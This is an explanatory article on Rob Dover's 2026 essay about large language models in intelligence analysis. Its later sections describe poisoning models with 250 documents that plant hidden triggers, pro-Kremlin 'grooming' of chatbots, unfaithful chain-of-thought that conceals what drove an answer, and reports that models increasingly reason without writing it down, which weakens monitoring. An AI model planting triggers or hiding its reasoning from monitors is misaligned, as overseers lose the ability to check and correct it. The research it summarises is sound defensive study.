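# Rob Dover on how AI and large language models change intelligence analysis

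## Who is Rob Dover, and what does he think AI changes in intelligence work?

Rob Dover is Professor of Intelligence and National Security at the University of Hull and dean of its business school. He studies how governments gather and use information about threats. He thinks large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can make intelligence analysts more productive, but he does not see them as replacements for analysts. He expects that using them well will take more human skill than before.

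He set this out most fully in "The impact of large language models on intelligence", a one-page essay of fewer than a thousand words. It appeared on 22 January 2026 in *Baltic Rim Economies*, a review of the Baltic Sea region published by Centrum Balticum, a foundation in Turku, Finland. The theme of that issue, the first of the year, was "Intelligence & Foresight". The essay gives a specialist's opinion without footnotes, data or experiments, and some of its claims would need a full paper to defend.

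Dover's University of Hull staff page, *Professor Rob Dover*, lists his research subjects as intelligence tradecraft and governments' use of intelligence. Tradecraft means the working methods of intelligence officers, such as how to meet spies unobserved or, for analysts, mostly the rules for weighing evidence and stating a judgement. In 2022 he published the book *Hacker, Influencer, Faker, Spy* and edited *A research agenda for intelligence studies and government* with Huw Dylan and Michael Goodman. The university also lists his press articles on sanctions and cyberspace in the Ukraine war. He writes for The Conversation, a website where academics address general readers, and his articles there include one on the strikes on Iran. His profile on the site lists "technological disruption" among his interests.

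### How intelligence is made

An intelligence service answers questions for people who have to make decisions. A minister might want to know whether an army gathering across the border is training or preparing to invade. Officials turn that worry into a question specific enough to investigate. Collectors then gather information, such as satellite photographs, intercepted radio traffic, a spy's report, and videos local people have posted online. Analysts put the pieces together, decide how much to trust each one, and write an intelligence assessment, which is a judgement of what is happening or likely to happen, based on incomplete and partly secret information. The minister reads it, decides whether to act, and usually comes back with another question.

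Teachers of the subject call this loop the intelligence cycle. Real intelligence work is messier (Tallat Shakoor's article in the same Centrum Balticum issue is titled "Escaping the intelligence cycle straitjacket?"), but the simple version is enough to follow an argument about AI and analysts.

The border example has a recent precedent. In 2022 the American and British governments made public their intelligence on Russia's preparations for a full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Mats Löfström, who chairs the Finnish parliament's intelligence oversight committee, calls this perhaps the most consequential case of intelligence services being open. Stephen Coulthart of the University at Albany, also writing for Centrum Balticum, notes that analysts outside government tracked the Russian troop movements before the invasion.

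Intelligence professionals classify information by how they collect it. Human intelligence (HUMINT) comes from people, often secret agents. An officer called a handler recruits these agents, questions them and keeps them loyal. Intercepts come from other people's calls, radio and data traffic. Imagery comes from satellites, aircraft and drones. Centrum Balticum defines geospatial intelligence as combining satellite imagery and location data with information from other sources. Open-source intelligence (OSINT) draws on whatever is public or for sale, including newspapers, social media, company records and the high-resolution satellite pictures that members of the public can now buy.

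Every one of these can mislead. Agents invent things, a man on an intercepted call may be boasting, and a photograph of tanks does not show their orders. Services therefore rely on all-source analysis, which weighs every kind of intelligence together. They also care a great deal about provenance, the record of where a piece of information came from and what people did to it on the way.

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. This lets it answer questions, summarise documents and write. Because it composes a likely answer rather than simply looking one up, it can also produce fluent sentences that are false.

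### The 2022 book: open the sources, shrink the secret state

Dover was calling for a different kind of intelligence service before LLMs drew wide public attention. In his account, agencies serve a national public but face opponents who work across borders and use technology to hide their identities. The public wants protection but fears over-reach by agencies it knows mainly from the news and spy fiction. In *Hacker, Influencer, Faker, Spy* (2022), Dover therefore argued for overhauling intelligence around open sources. This would shrink the secret state, the part of government whose work is classified, while still giving governments the knowledge they need.

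Secrecy makes it hard for intelligence agencies to use outside experts, which is one reason they might prefer information that nobody needs a clearance to read. In a blog post, *Robert Dover's "Hacker, Influencer, Faker, Spy"*, Dover (2023) reproduced a passage from his book on two ways an agency can get an academic's help. It can host a workshop, but the choice of topic reveals what the agency does not know. In his invented example, a workshop on Chinese 5G equipment would clearly hint at a worry about the security of future networks. Or the agency can bring the academic inside, but it must then sponsor a security clearance, issue passes and perhaps a laptop, assign staff to manage the newcomer, and write a business case to justify the expense. The academic must also accept an intrusive background check and limits on what he or she may publish.

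Besides efficiency, Dover is concerned with the political role of intelligence in western democracies, where he says it shapes and polices the terms in which people understand society and threats. In the blog piece he said that page 99 leaves out this concept, which he thinks is really important. The first half of the book is titled "Enforcing Liberal Hegemony" and the second "The Public Consumption of Intelligence". The book covers spy novels, films and video games because he finds the same framing of society and threats in them.

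Professional readers disagreed about the book. In *Intelligence Officer's Bookshelf*, Hayden Peake (2023), who reviews books for the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, called the prose impenetrable and wrote that Dover seems to think open sources are new to the profession, "a frequent misconception". On the book's evidence, he also found it hard to accept Dover's conclusion that the internet and other networked communications have disrupted government intelligence. The publisher's page has more favorable comments, including Michael Goodman's prediction that the book will become "the gold standard for years to come". Goodman's praise deserves somewhat less weight because he co-edited a book with Dover that same year.

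Peake is right that intelligence services monitored foreign newspapers and broadcasts long before the internet, but Dover wants to change how much intelligence work relies on such sources. The supply of public information has changed too. Stanford HAI's interview *Re-Imagining Espionage in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of the American raid on Osama bin Laden. Pakistan's military did not see the helicopters coming, but a local man heard them and described the scene live on Twitter.

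A harder problem for the book is that open sources can leave out an opponent's intentions. In the same Centrum Balticum issue as Dover, Sir David Omand, a former head of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, defines secret intelligence as information that people who may mean harm do not want known, about their hostile intentions as well as their capabilities. A satellite or a passer-by can see troops move, but only a handful of people may know whether the leader who sent them means to attack, and no amount of public video will reliably reveal it. So the case for a smaller secret state is weaker for questions about what an opponent has decided than for questions about what he has and is doing.

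Another objection is ethical. In *The ethical problems of 'intelligence–AI'*, Ross Bellaby (2024) argues that open-source intelligence is not necessarily ethical, because agencies that use AI to collect social media posts in bulk violate the privacy, consent and autonomy of the people who wrote them. A state that classified less information could still increase its surveillance. Dover ended the book by writing that there is a better way to do intelligence but no obvious path to it.

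The book discusses AI, but not as its main subject. In the blog piece, Dover described the ending as "a brief example of futurology" about automation, AI, quantum computing and the metaverse. He looked only five years ahead because teachers of intelligence analysis generally treat that as the span over which a prediction "will hold some water". Peake, by contrast, recalled lengthy comments on AI's potential. The book came out on 26 October 2022, five weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so readers have to go to the essay for Dover's view of language models in particular.

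### The 2026 essay: from scarce to abundant information

Dover begins his essay for Centrum Balticum by saying that information science used to be about making meaning from scarce data. For intelligence, that meant paying attention to provenance and processing the material accurately. With AI and LLMs, the field has to deal with abundant data, the speed at which it arrives, and the question of how far to trust a machine's assessment of it.

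He then says that the analyst's role is changing into "identifying where the machine is making errors". He doesn't explain how this follows from abundance, but the link is easy to infer. When reports are few, an analyst can read every one, and the main danger is that a report never arrives. When there are millions of posts, images and recordings, nobody can read them all, so a machine must first select, translate or summarise what a person will see. The mistakes that matter then include the machine's own, such as overlooking an item, misreading a sentence or finding a pattern in noise, and the analyst is the obvious person to catch them.

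The premise looks solid for imagery and other sensor data. Giangiuseppe Pili of James Madison University, writing in the same Centrum Balticum issue as Dover, says that drones, ground sensors and satellites in the Ukraine war produced more data than people could analyse, which is why militaries trained machines to process it. The premise holds less well for secrets. Information about the hostile intentions Omand describes is about as scarce as it ever was, and an agency with one well-placed agent in a foreign ministry still has to judge how much to believe that agent. Dover's reversal best describes open sources, which in 2022 he wanted agencies to build on.

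The agencies already knew most of this. In April 2020 three researchers at the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, published a report on AI that GCHQ had commissioned. One of them, Alexander Babuta, told The Next Web (2020) that AI would help agencies with "the technical challenge of information overload". They also warned in the report that AI is not a sufficient alternative to human judgement, according to ITPro's *UK spies need AI to counter cyber threats, says GCHQ report*. Agencies' interest in AI dates back to at least 1964, when the CIA was worried about Soviet advances in "artificial-intelligence", according to Thomas Mulligan's *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026). Mulligan, a RAND Corporation researcher and former CIA officer, shares some of Dover's caution, as his subtitle, "Why Human Intelligence Still Matters", suggests.

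Dover says the analyst's job is to find the machine's errors. This is more specific than saying that human judgement remains necessary, and it affects whom an agency hires and how it trains them. An analyst needs to know a good deal about the Russian navy, for example, to spot a wrong answer about it, and ideally should also know something about how LLMs go wrong. Dover recognises the risk that analysts who rely on the machine will lose their skills. He adds that even the most sophisticated systems are highly vulnerable to manipulation by adversaries, so adversaries will have planted some of the errors that analysts have to find.

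Dover's central claim, which he makes in Centrum Balticum, is that LLMs are most useful in intelligence when they "enhance and augment the productivity of intelligence analysts" rather than replace them. He suggests using them for tasks such as spotting outliers and searching the transcripts of agents' interviews. He also considers at some length whether a model could learn to respond like a Finn, but says that even this model should only ever be a simulator for developing hypotheses, never a substitute for the all-source mix.

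Dover's thesis is about the models that agencies could use in January 2026 and for some years afterwards, so better models could prove it wrong. He writes that LLMs are "currently" most useful as aids to analysts and do "not yet" replace the art of handling agents, and he rules out savings in labour only for the short to medium term. He comes closest to claiming a permanent limit when he says that handling "remains a uniquely human to human relationship", but that remark follows the "not yet". He does not argue anywhere in the essay that an analyst's job is beyond a machine in principle.

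## Which intelligence tasks can language models help with?

Dover bases his argument that LLMs can aid productivity on a handful of tasks, most of which he covers in a sentence or less in his Centrum Balticum essay. He does not explain how a model would do any of them, and LLMs are much better suited to some than to others.

### Outliers, questions and shifting words

Dover calls LLMs "powerful pattern matchers" and thinks spotting outliers is an obvious use for them. An LLM turns a passage of text into a long list of numbers, and passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. Software can compare a thousand harbour notices this way and pick out the one whose numbers are furthest from the rest, such as a notice closing a channel for no stated reason. An LLM also estimates how likely each next word is, so software can flag very unlikely wording. Both methods only find what is unusual,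 and a person who knows the harbour has to guess whether the cause is a submarine or a dredger. For plain figures, such as ship speeds, ordinary statistics can find outliers with less computing.

He also expects analysts to refine their research questions in dialogue with a model. An analyst who asks whether a neighbouring state is preparing for war might get back narrower questions, such as whether the army has cancelled leave, called up reservists or moved blood supplies forward. The analyst strikes out those that nobody could answer and asks for more. Dover adds that this dialogue can affect the model's future assessments. Within one conversation it does, because everything typed so far becomes part of the input for the next answer. An analyst who keeps hinting at an invasion may therefore get more and more answers about one. The underlying model normally stays the same unless somebody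 retrains it, though some software saves notes between sessions. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in *Studies in Intelligence*, warns that generative models create many convincing but wrong hypotheses, so a long list of ideas is a poor sign of a thorough search.

Horizon scanning means looking for early signs of a change that nobody has asked about yet. Dover thinks LLMs could "radically enhance" it by showing where terminology builds up and how it shifts over time and between places. An agency might collect ten years of dated regional newspapers and have a model sort every use of a term by its meaning in context. Suppose officials in one border province begin calling a foreign minority "compatriots", and ministers in the capital adopt the word a year later. A word count would catch that only if somebody already knew which word to count. A model can also group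 phrases in several languages that express the same idea. Horizon scanning seems to me the strongest item on Dover's list.

The drift can also come from changes in the collection. If two liberal papers close, the language of the remaining ones will look like a change in the national mood.

### Joining sources and checking agents

Multimodal models take images, video and sound as well as text. They convert all of these into a common numerical form, so an analyst could ask for everything connected with one armoured brigade and get back a satellite picture, an intercepted call and a local news item. Dover expects this to make an LLM "a highly sophisticated assessor" of all of them together. In *Emergent Intelligence*, Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen (2025) similarly expect AI to change from a tool into a collaborator, with multimodal models drawing on many sources while officers guide the hypotheses.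 One is a retired CIA officer and the other two work on digital strategy at the agency, but the views are their own.

They also want AI to "synthesize new data to fill gaps", which is hard to reconcile with Dover's insistence on provenance, because an invented data point has none. Combining sources in one model also adds a risk. All-source analysis works best when an error in one source doesn't affect the others, but if the same model interprets the picture, the call and the article, one mistaken idea about the brigade can distort all three interpretations.

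In human intelligence, Dover would use LLMs to examine transcripts, find falsehoods and link them to patterns. A model can compare what an agent said in March with what he said in June, match names and dates, and check both accounts against other reports. These checks find contradictions, which are an imperfect sign of lying because an honest agent with a poor memory will contradict himself and a careful liar may not.

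Mulligan points out that careful lying is getting easier. An agent can load his past reports, his colleagues' names and his office's structure into a model on his own computer and get plausible stories to sell. Those stories could be consistent with everything he said before, which would count in his favour when his transcripts are checked. Mulligan also mentions a system that separated liars from truth-tellers with 98 per cent accuracy in a laboratory, though he expects worse results in the field. That system uses facial movements, gaze and head position, which a written transcript doesn't record.

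### Open and closed models

Dover says that public, open LLMs are good at drawing together open-source material, while closed ones need curated data to do the same work. The AI industry usually uses "open" differently, to describe a model whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, anyone may download. An agency could download such a model and run it on an isolated network, and the system would then be closed in Dover's sense.

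An open system with a search tool can find today's web pages, translate them and summarise them with links. Its weakness for a secret service is that using it means sending questions outside the organisation. A month of queries about one missile factory could reveal far more about the service's interests than the academic workshops in Dover's 2022 book.

A closed system keeps questions inside the organisation. Staff load chosen documents into a database, software finds the passages relevant to a question, and the model composes an answer from them. Staff can also train the model further on the documents. The answer depends heavily on which documents they choose. If nobody loaded the provincial newspapers, the model cannot use what was in them.

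### What the CIA says it is doing

The CIA's public account overlaps with Dover's list but begins with more routine tasks. An Aspen Institute paper (2024) describes how the agency uses AI to triage, translate and transcribe material so that analysts can get through more of it.

In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, announced plans for AI "coworkers" in the agency's analytic platforms. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) quotes him as saying "It won't do the thinking for our analysts". The software would help draft key judgments, edit for clarity, compare drafts with tradecraft standards and flag trends. In Politico's account, reposted in Simple News Channel's *CIA is trusting AI to help analyze* (2026), Ellis describes "a kind of classified version of generative AI", which is a closed model in Dover's terms.

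Dover's list of tasks does not include drafting, which is hard to separate from thinking. An assessment's key judgments are its main conclusions and often the only part a minister reads. Whoever drafts them first decides what the assessment is about, and an analyst who improves the wording may never ask whether a different conclusion should come first.

Ellis also disclosed that the CIA had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes it as written without human involvement. Defense One and Politico paraphrase this part of the speech, and neither gives the report's subject or readers or compares it with an analyst's work. Although the announcement is good evidence that the CIA is willing to let a machine write a report, it is very weak evidence of the report's quality.

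Ellis expects that within a decade officers will manage teams of AI agents, which are programs that carry out several steps of a task on their own, and that the CIA will treat AI as an "autonomous mission partner". If that happens, Dover's claims about the short to medium term could still hold, but his description of a model that helps one analyst at a time would be out of date.

### The co-pilot argument

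In 2023, three scholars at King's College London, one of whom had edited a book with Dover the year before, took a position much like his. They argued that generative AI was most useful, for the time being, as a "co-pilot" for experienced analysts. It could write summaries, timelines and profiles, leaving people more time to do what they do best, which is to apply expertise, unwritten knowledge and what the philosopher Isaiah Berlin called a "sense of reality". They also warned governments against treating LLMs as a chance to cut staff, noting that American agencies had neglected human intelligence in favour of technology before the attacks of September 2001.

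Their best suggestions are for reviewing finished work. An analyst could ask a model for any evidence that contradicts a key judgment, or have it search years of reports for assumptions that had become conventional wisdom. This reverses the roles in Dover's account, where the analyst checks the machine's work for errors. It is also fairly safe, since a bad objection wastes only the time it takes to dismiss it.

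Some insiders think using language models as a co-pilot is too modest. In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, argues for a broader change in how agencies think about their craft and warns that American intelligence could become obsolete "before it knows it". The impatience comes from people who have worked in intelligence as well as from companies that sell software.

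### Can a machine handle an agent?

Mulligan, a former case officer (the American term for a handler), seems at first to support Dover's view that handling agents remains "uniquely human". He argues that AI will make human sources more valuable, because when every state can afford good satellite pictures and automated analysis, the advantage goes to the one with a source on the inside. Human sources can also identify fakes. In Mulligan's example, a hostile state produces ten deepfake phone calls for every real call worth intercepting, and an agent inside its government can say which ones took place. And if people can no longer trust electronic messages, old methods such as leaving a package at a hidden spot become attractive again.

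But this is an argument for human agents, and Dover's claim is about their handlers. Mulligan concedes that frontier models already rival people at persuasion in specific, bounded settings. He suggests that officers use a secured LLM to prepare for meetings, including advice on which topics to avoid and how to dress. He also suggests that stations consider an "AI officer" for first contact with walk-ins, strangers who offer secrets and are mostly fabricators, disturbed people or bait.

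In September 2025, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American nonprofit that works on technology and national security, published *The Digital Case Officer*. The report proposes using AI to find potential agents, profile them and hold hundreds of long conversations with them at once under false identities. Once an agent is recruited, AI could give them security advice, watch for signs of stress and adjust their payments. The report illustrates the proposal with a story written by an LLM, in which software spends a week befriending a disillusioned foreign researcher on a message board before a human officer takes over and arranges to meet. Because the story is invented, it isn't evidence that the proposal would work.

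SCSP is inconsistent about whether AI can build trust. It describes an AI keeping up friendly small talk for months "until trust is established", but says elsewhere that an algorithm cannot build the trust that leads someone to betray their country. These claims are compatible only if early online rapport differs from the trust of a person who risks prison or death. SCSP's safeguards roughly follow this distinction by requiring an accountable human to make the final decision to recruit and to approve an agent's tasks. SCSP also warns that an agent who discovered he had risked his life for a machine might feel betrayed and stop cooperating.

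That warning supports Dover's claim better than any argument about the limits of software, because agents may insist on a human handler even if a machine could say all the right things. "Uniquely human" already looks too strong for the work of finding, profiling and first approaching a possible agent. Neither Mulligan nor SCSP reports a trial in which AI ran a real agent, and the CIA still plans for its officers to run agents themselves. Its director, John Ratcliffe, wants more officers to be as comfortable with code as with handling sources, according to the CIA's *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit* (2026).

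### Training a model to be Finnish

In the longest example in his essay, Dover asks whether he could train an LLM "to think in a Finnish way", using Finnish language, literature, idioms, schooling and other local particulars. In practice this would mean training an existing model further on Finnish material, so that its predictions move towards what a Finn would write. An analyst could then show it a story, for instance that NATO membership has made Lapland a target, and ask for a reaction.

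Dover thinks the model might predict how Finns would receive various narratives, or which deceptions they are likely to fall for. It could also serve as a Finnish red team, the side that plays the opponent in an exercise. Dover does not discuss that the first two uses would be just as useful to a foreign propagandist.

Dover raises several objections to his own idea. The designer may build in a stereotype, give too much or too little weight to supposedly essential books, or miss the country's many subcultures. A model trained on Finland's national epic, the *Kalevala*, and its school curriculum would reflect what Finland teaches, which may differ from what a welder in Oulu thinks. Dover proposes using many models, divided by age, education and region, and calibrating them against evidence collected from real people. Even then, he thinks capturing enough nuance would be "incredibly difficult".

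Modelling every combination of five age groups, three levels of education and five regions takes 75 models. A survey of 1,500 Finns would provide an average of 20 people to calibrate each one.

In the end, Dover accepts a simulator that gives the analyst more empathy. He hopes this would reduce mirror-imaging, the error of assuming that foreigners will think and act as the analyst would.

### How well do simulated people match real ones?

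Survey researchers have been testing a method called "silicon sampling", which closely resembles Dover's model. They give an LLM a description of a respondent, ask it the survey's questions and compare its answers with those of real people. The method became popular in 2023, when Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 the backgrounds of real participants in an American election study. According to *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026), the simulated answers had correlations of 0.90 to 0.94 with the human ones, where 1 would be a perfect match.

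Ku (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, ran a more demanding test, with fairly encouraging results. Using a Taiwanese survey on the 2024 election, Ku gave three LLMs a person's answers to some questions and had them predict the same person's answers to entirely different ones. The LLMs were right 52 per cent of the time without being trained on answers from the same population. A conventional statistical model that had this training did less than six percentage points better.

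Accuracy was 67 per cent on partisan attitudes but only 23 per cent on sovereignty, which is surely the subject a foreign service would most want to forecast in Taiwan. Ku also started with each person's real answers, whereas Dover's Finnish model would start mainly with texts.

The less favourable study is closer to Dover's example because it compares countries. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) tested two LLMs on 42 questions from the European Social Survey in 30 countries. The LLMs' answers matched real national results moderately well, but the match varied by question. A plain average of neighbouring countries' results estimated national levels more accurately. For Finland, an analyst could average the Swedish, Norwegian and Estonian results in an afternoon.

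Other work supports Dover's worry about subcultures. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026), Tan and colleagues found that simulation in Singapore was more accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian personas and much less accurate for Malays aged 35 to 44. *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026) describes research in which models did worst on sensitive subjects because their answers moved towards what is socially acceptable. Hostile propaganda often appeals to resentments that people would not openly admit, so a model with this bias could badly underestimate its effect.

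Dover's remedy, calibration, may help, but it can backfire. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) finds that fine-tuning on surveys erases differences between cultures, as does the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. An agency that calibrated its 75 simulated Finns this way would need to check that they still differed from one another.

The Taiwanese and European studies both used models with downloadable weights, which tend to trail the best commercial ones, so newer systems may score higher. The evidence is also more encouraging for forecasting how people will receive a narrative. This requires predicting how much a message changes opinion, which may be easier to simulate than a whole outlook. The European study cites research in which GPT-4 predicted such effects in 70 survey experiments with Americans, though these models probably have more text about Americans than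 about any other population.

Reducing mirror-imaging requires less accuracy than forecasting does. An analyst who assumes that Finns see conscription as the British do needs a plausible alternative to consider, but that alternative doesn't have to be accurate to within five percentage points. A model working from country-level assumptions could, however, replace the analyst's own outlook with a national stereotype. The survey studies compare models with respondents, so they don't show whether analysts who use such a model understand foreigners better. An agency could test this by giving the simulator to half of its trainees and comparing how well the two halves predict the next Finnish opinion poll.

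## How can analysts catch a model's errors, and does AI save them work?

Every use of LLMs that Dover recommends depends on an analyst noticing when the model is wrong. In his Centrum Balticum essay, he covers the two dangers to this, lost skill and manipulation by adversaries, in about half a sentence each and spends more space on remedies.

### Losing the skill to check

A new analyst learns what an ordinary month in a foreign navy looks like by reading hundreds of dull reports. If a model summarises those reports from the analyst's first day, the analyst has little to compare the summaries with. Older colleagues who learned by reading full reports could go on catching errors for years, so the agency might not notice that newer analysts are worse at it until the older ones retire.

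Dover is probably right that using LLMs well will take more skill, but analysts won't develop that skill just because their agency needs it. The agency could even end up training analysts who are less skilled than its current ones.

There is little evidence on over-trust. In an experiment described in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), 1,364 people answered a series of questions under three conditions. Differences in speed appeared only gradually, which suggests that repeatedly seeing an LLM's answers and its stated confidence made people answer faster. Measuring whether people also lost skill would require testing them again without the model after some months of using it.

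Some analysts have had the opposite experience. Dstl's *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), a guide from the British defence ministry's research laboratory, describes analysts who felt they were "baby-sitting a narrow-minded genius". Those analysts were using older systems, though. As errors become rarer, it gets harder to keep looking for them, and a reader who finds a mistake in only one of every five hundred summaries will probably stop checking.

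Airports have this problem with baggage screeners, who almost never see a gun, so the software sometimes adds a fake one to the X-ray image. An agency could similarly insert known mistakes into a few summaries and record which analysts catch them, as long as it removes the mistakes afterwards.

### How few documents does it take to poison a model?

Data poisoning means planting false or misleading material so that an AI system learns or retrieves it. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), a team from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, or weights. They found that 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, but 100 were not. The largest models had more than 20 times as much clean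 text as the smallest, so the poison made up only 0.00016 per cent of their training text. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which for a large model is an impractical amount of text.

The poisoned models produced gibberish when given a trigger phrase and otherwise behaved normally. In smaller experiments, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. Nobody in the study tried to plant a false belief, such as that a certain regiment does not exist. Planting one may well be harder, because ordinary text contains evidence against a false belief but nothing about an invented trigger. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language switch. The 13 billion parameters in the study is also small compared with the leading commercial models.

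Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a finished model to a purpose. An attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share of the total. So an agency that fine-tunes a model on a million captured documents, for the kind of closed system Dover describes, cannot assume the model is safe just because only a few hundred of the documents are poisoned.

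### The Pravda dispute

The best-known case of suspected poisoning is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that produced more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten leading chatbots on false claims from the network in early 2025. According to Gizmodo's *Russia Is Grooming Global AI Models to Cite Propaganda Sources*, the chatbots repeated the claims in 33.55 per cent of cases, debunked them in 48.22 per cent and gave no answer in the rest.

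Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) got a much lower figure in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School *Misinformation Review*. They put 13 prompts to four chatbots from Manchester and Bern and collected 416 answers. Only 5 per cent supported the false claims, and 8 per cent cited a Pravda site, usually while casting doubt on it. Alyukov and colleagues criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full prompts or its coding scheme, and for counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with answers that repeated it. Their own study is small, and they call it preliminary.

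They blame data voids, which are topics that reliable sources barely cover, so a chatbot searching the web finds only unreliable ones. In *AI and Data Voids* (2025), NewsGuard's McKenzie Sadeghi also writes about these gaps, but as something that propagandists exploit. So the two sides disagree mostly about how far Russia is deliberately manipulating the chatbots. An analyst misled by a false article has the same problem whether or not Russia meant the chatbot to repeat it.

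Alyukov and colleagues say ordinary users are unlikely to see this material, because it appears only when someone asks a very specific question about a poorly covered topic. The 320 answers to narrow prompts contained 34 citations of Pravda sites, about one for every nine answers, while the 96 answers about widely debunked claims contained none. That pattern is rather worrying for intelligence analysts, who routinely ask narrow questions, such as ones about a training ground near Odesa.

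Both studies mainly concern what chatbots find when they search. An agency can block the sites, but it cannot easily remove what a model has already learned. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's digital research lab, DFRLab, searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on, for the network's articles. The archive held 37 English-language Pravda articles in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. DFRLab could not test whether models had learned from them, because the large open model it used had a training cutoff of December 2023.

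DFRLab's tests on older propaganda gave mixed results. Given the opening sentence of an article by the Russian broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, the model completed the rest almost word for word. It reproduced nothing from another Russian campaign, which has nearly 10,000 archived pages. DFRLab concludes that propaganda has already compromised training data. But a model that can reproduce an article from its first line may still label it false when asked.

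Dover's statement that even the most sophisticated systems are "highly vulnerable" therefore goes further than the public evidence supports. The danger is real for systems that search the open web and for small models with hidden triggers. None of these studies showed that a foreign intelligence service had planted a claim in a leading model. A service that had done so would presumably keep it secret, so agencies still have good reason to prepare.

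### Dover's remedies, applied to one report

Suppose an agency's model reports that a foreign air-defence regiment has probably left its barracks for the coast. It cites a local news story, a resident's post, an intercepted call from a driver and a report from an agent. Dover would check this in six ways, though he describes none in detail.

He takes the phrase "provenance by design" from others and compares it to privacy by design, in which engineers build in protection from the start. Each document would carry its record from the moment of collection, including anything software did to it. Here the record shows that the journalist wrote the news story from the resident's post, so the four sources are really three. It also shows that the resident opened the account last week. No comparable record exists for most of the text that trained the model.

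Dover also wants "a testable action log" for each phase of the work. It would record the search terms, the passages given to the model, the model version, the exact prompt and every later edit, so that a colleague could repeat the steps. The colleague who repeats them notices that the driver said he *would be* driving to the coast, but the translation software put this in the past tense.

Gerald McMahon, a senior American intelligence analyst, draws similar requirements from the American rules for his profession, which followed a faulty 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. McMahon (2024) says in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* that an AI tool must cite its source documents, quote them exactly and keep facts apart from interpretation. If surveillance officers saw a suspect drive through stop lights and the wrong way down a one-way street, the tool should report that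 before it calls the driving evasive. Much of what Dover asks for is therefore existing tradecraft applied to a new tool, which makes it easier to teach.

Dover doesn't explain what he means by stress tests with "counter-poisoning techniques". In a sensible version, the analyst would copy the collection, remove some documents, add some false ones and see whether the conclusion changes. When the analyst removes the resident's post and the news story based on it, the conclusion weakens from "probably" to "possibly", so it depended heavily on a week-old account. This test can find bad documents, but it would probably miss a hidden trigger in the model, because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears.

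Triangulation means checking a claim against several independent sources. For example, an analyst could check a model's claim about a regiment against a satellite picture, which might show the regiment's vehicle sheds half empty. Asking a different chatbot would be a much poorer check, since Alyukov and colleagues saw several chatbots support false claims when given the same prompts.

Varying the prompt shows whether the analyst's wording produced the answer. The analyst first asks the same question several times to learn how much the answers differ by chance. Chatbots in the *Misinformation Review* study sometimes differed from their earlier answers on whether they supported a false claim. Three of the chatbots did so 3 to 4 per cent of the time, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash 17 per cent of the time. The analyst then compares the answers to "Is the regiment still in its barracks?" and "Why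 has the regiment left?" The second question assumes the regiment has left, so the model writes an essay on preparations for war.

Buying a more capable model may not fix this. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) tested fourteen frontier LLMs on data with known right answers. The models that were most accurate with neutral prompts were often the easiest to push towards another conclusion.

Finally, Dover wants analysts to look for evidence that would prove the conclusion wrong. If the whole regiment had gone, the barracks kitchen would have stopped ordering bread. The analyst asks collectors to check, and they report that orders have fallen by half. The analyst now writes that about half the regiment has left for unknown reasons, and asks superiors to help find out whether the army has planned an exercise. This report is better than the model's, but it took two days instead of ten seconds.

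### Can a model show how it weighs evidence?

Dover also asks for "transparency over the way that the LLM weighs its evidence". Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, but that text may not provide the transparency he wants.

A model's written reasoning is a poor guide to what happened inside the model. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites an experiment in which reordering the options in multiple-choice questions cut accuracy by up to 36 per cent, yet the models' explanations never mentioned the order. When researchers include the correct answer in a prompt as a hint, models often invent a derivation that leads to it without disclosing the hint's influence, according to *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of such research. So a model might write that it based its conclusion about the regiment on the intercepted call's content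 when the real cause was that the call came first in the pile.

Analysts may also have less of this text to read. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some are weakening faster than they had expected. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, gives the clearest example. Without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about six minutes for earlier models.

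*AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models and that the company did not intend this. The trend looks likely to continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that models that predict text better can also do more reasoning without writing it down.

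AISI is mainly worried about misbehaving AI agents, and a mathematics problem isn't an intelligence assessment. A model's written reasoning is still worth reading. In *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (May 2026), AISI judged that existing oversight methods largely work well for today's systems. If a model writes that it ignored the agent's report, the analyst should find out why, though the analyst learns very little when no such statement appears.

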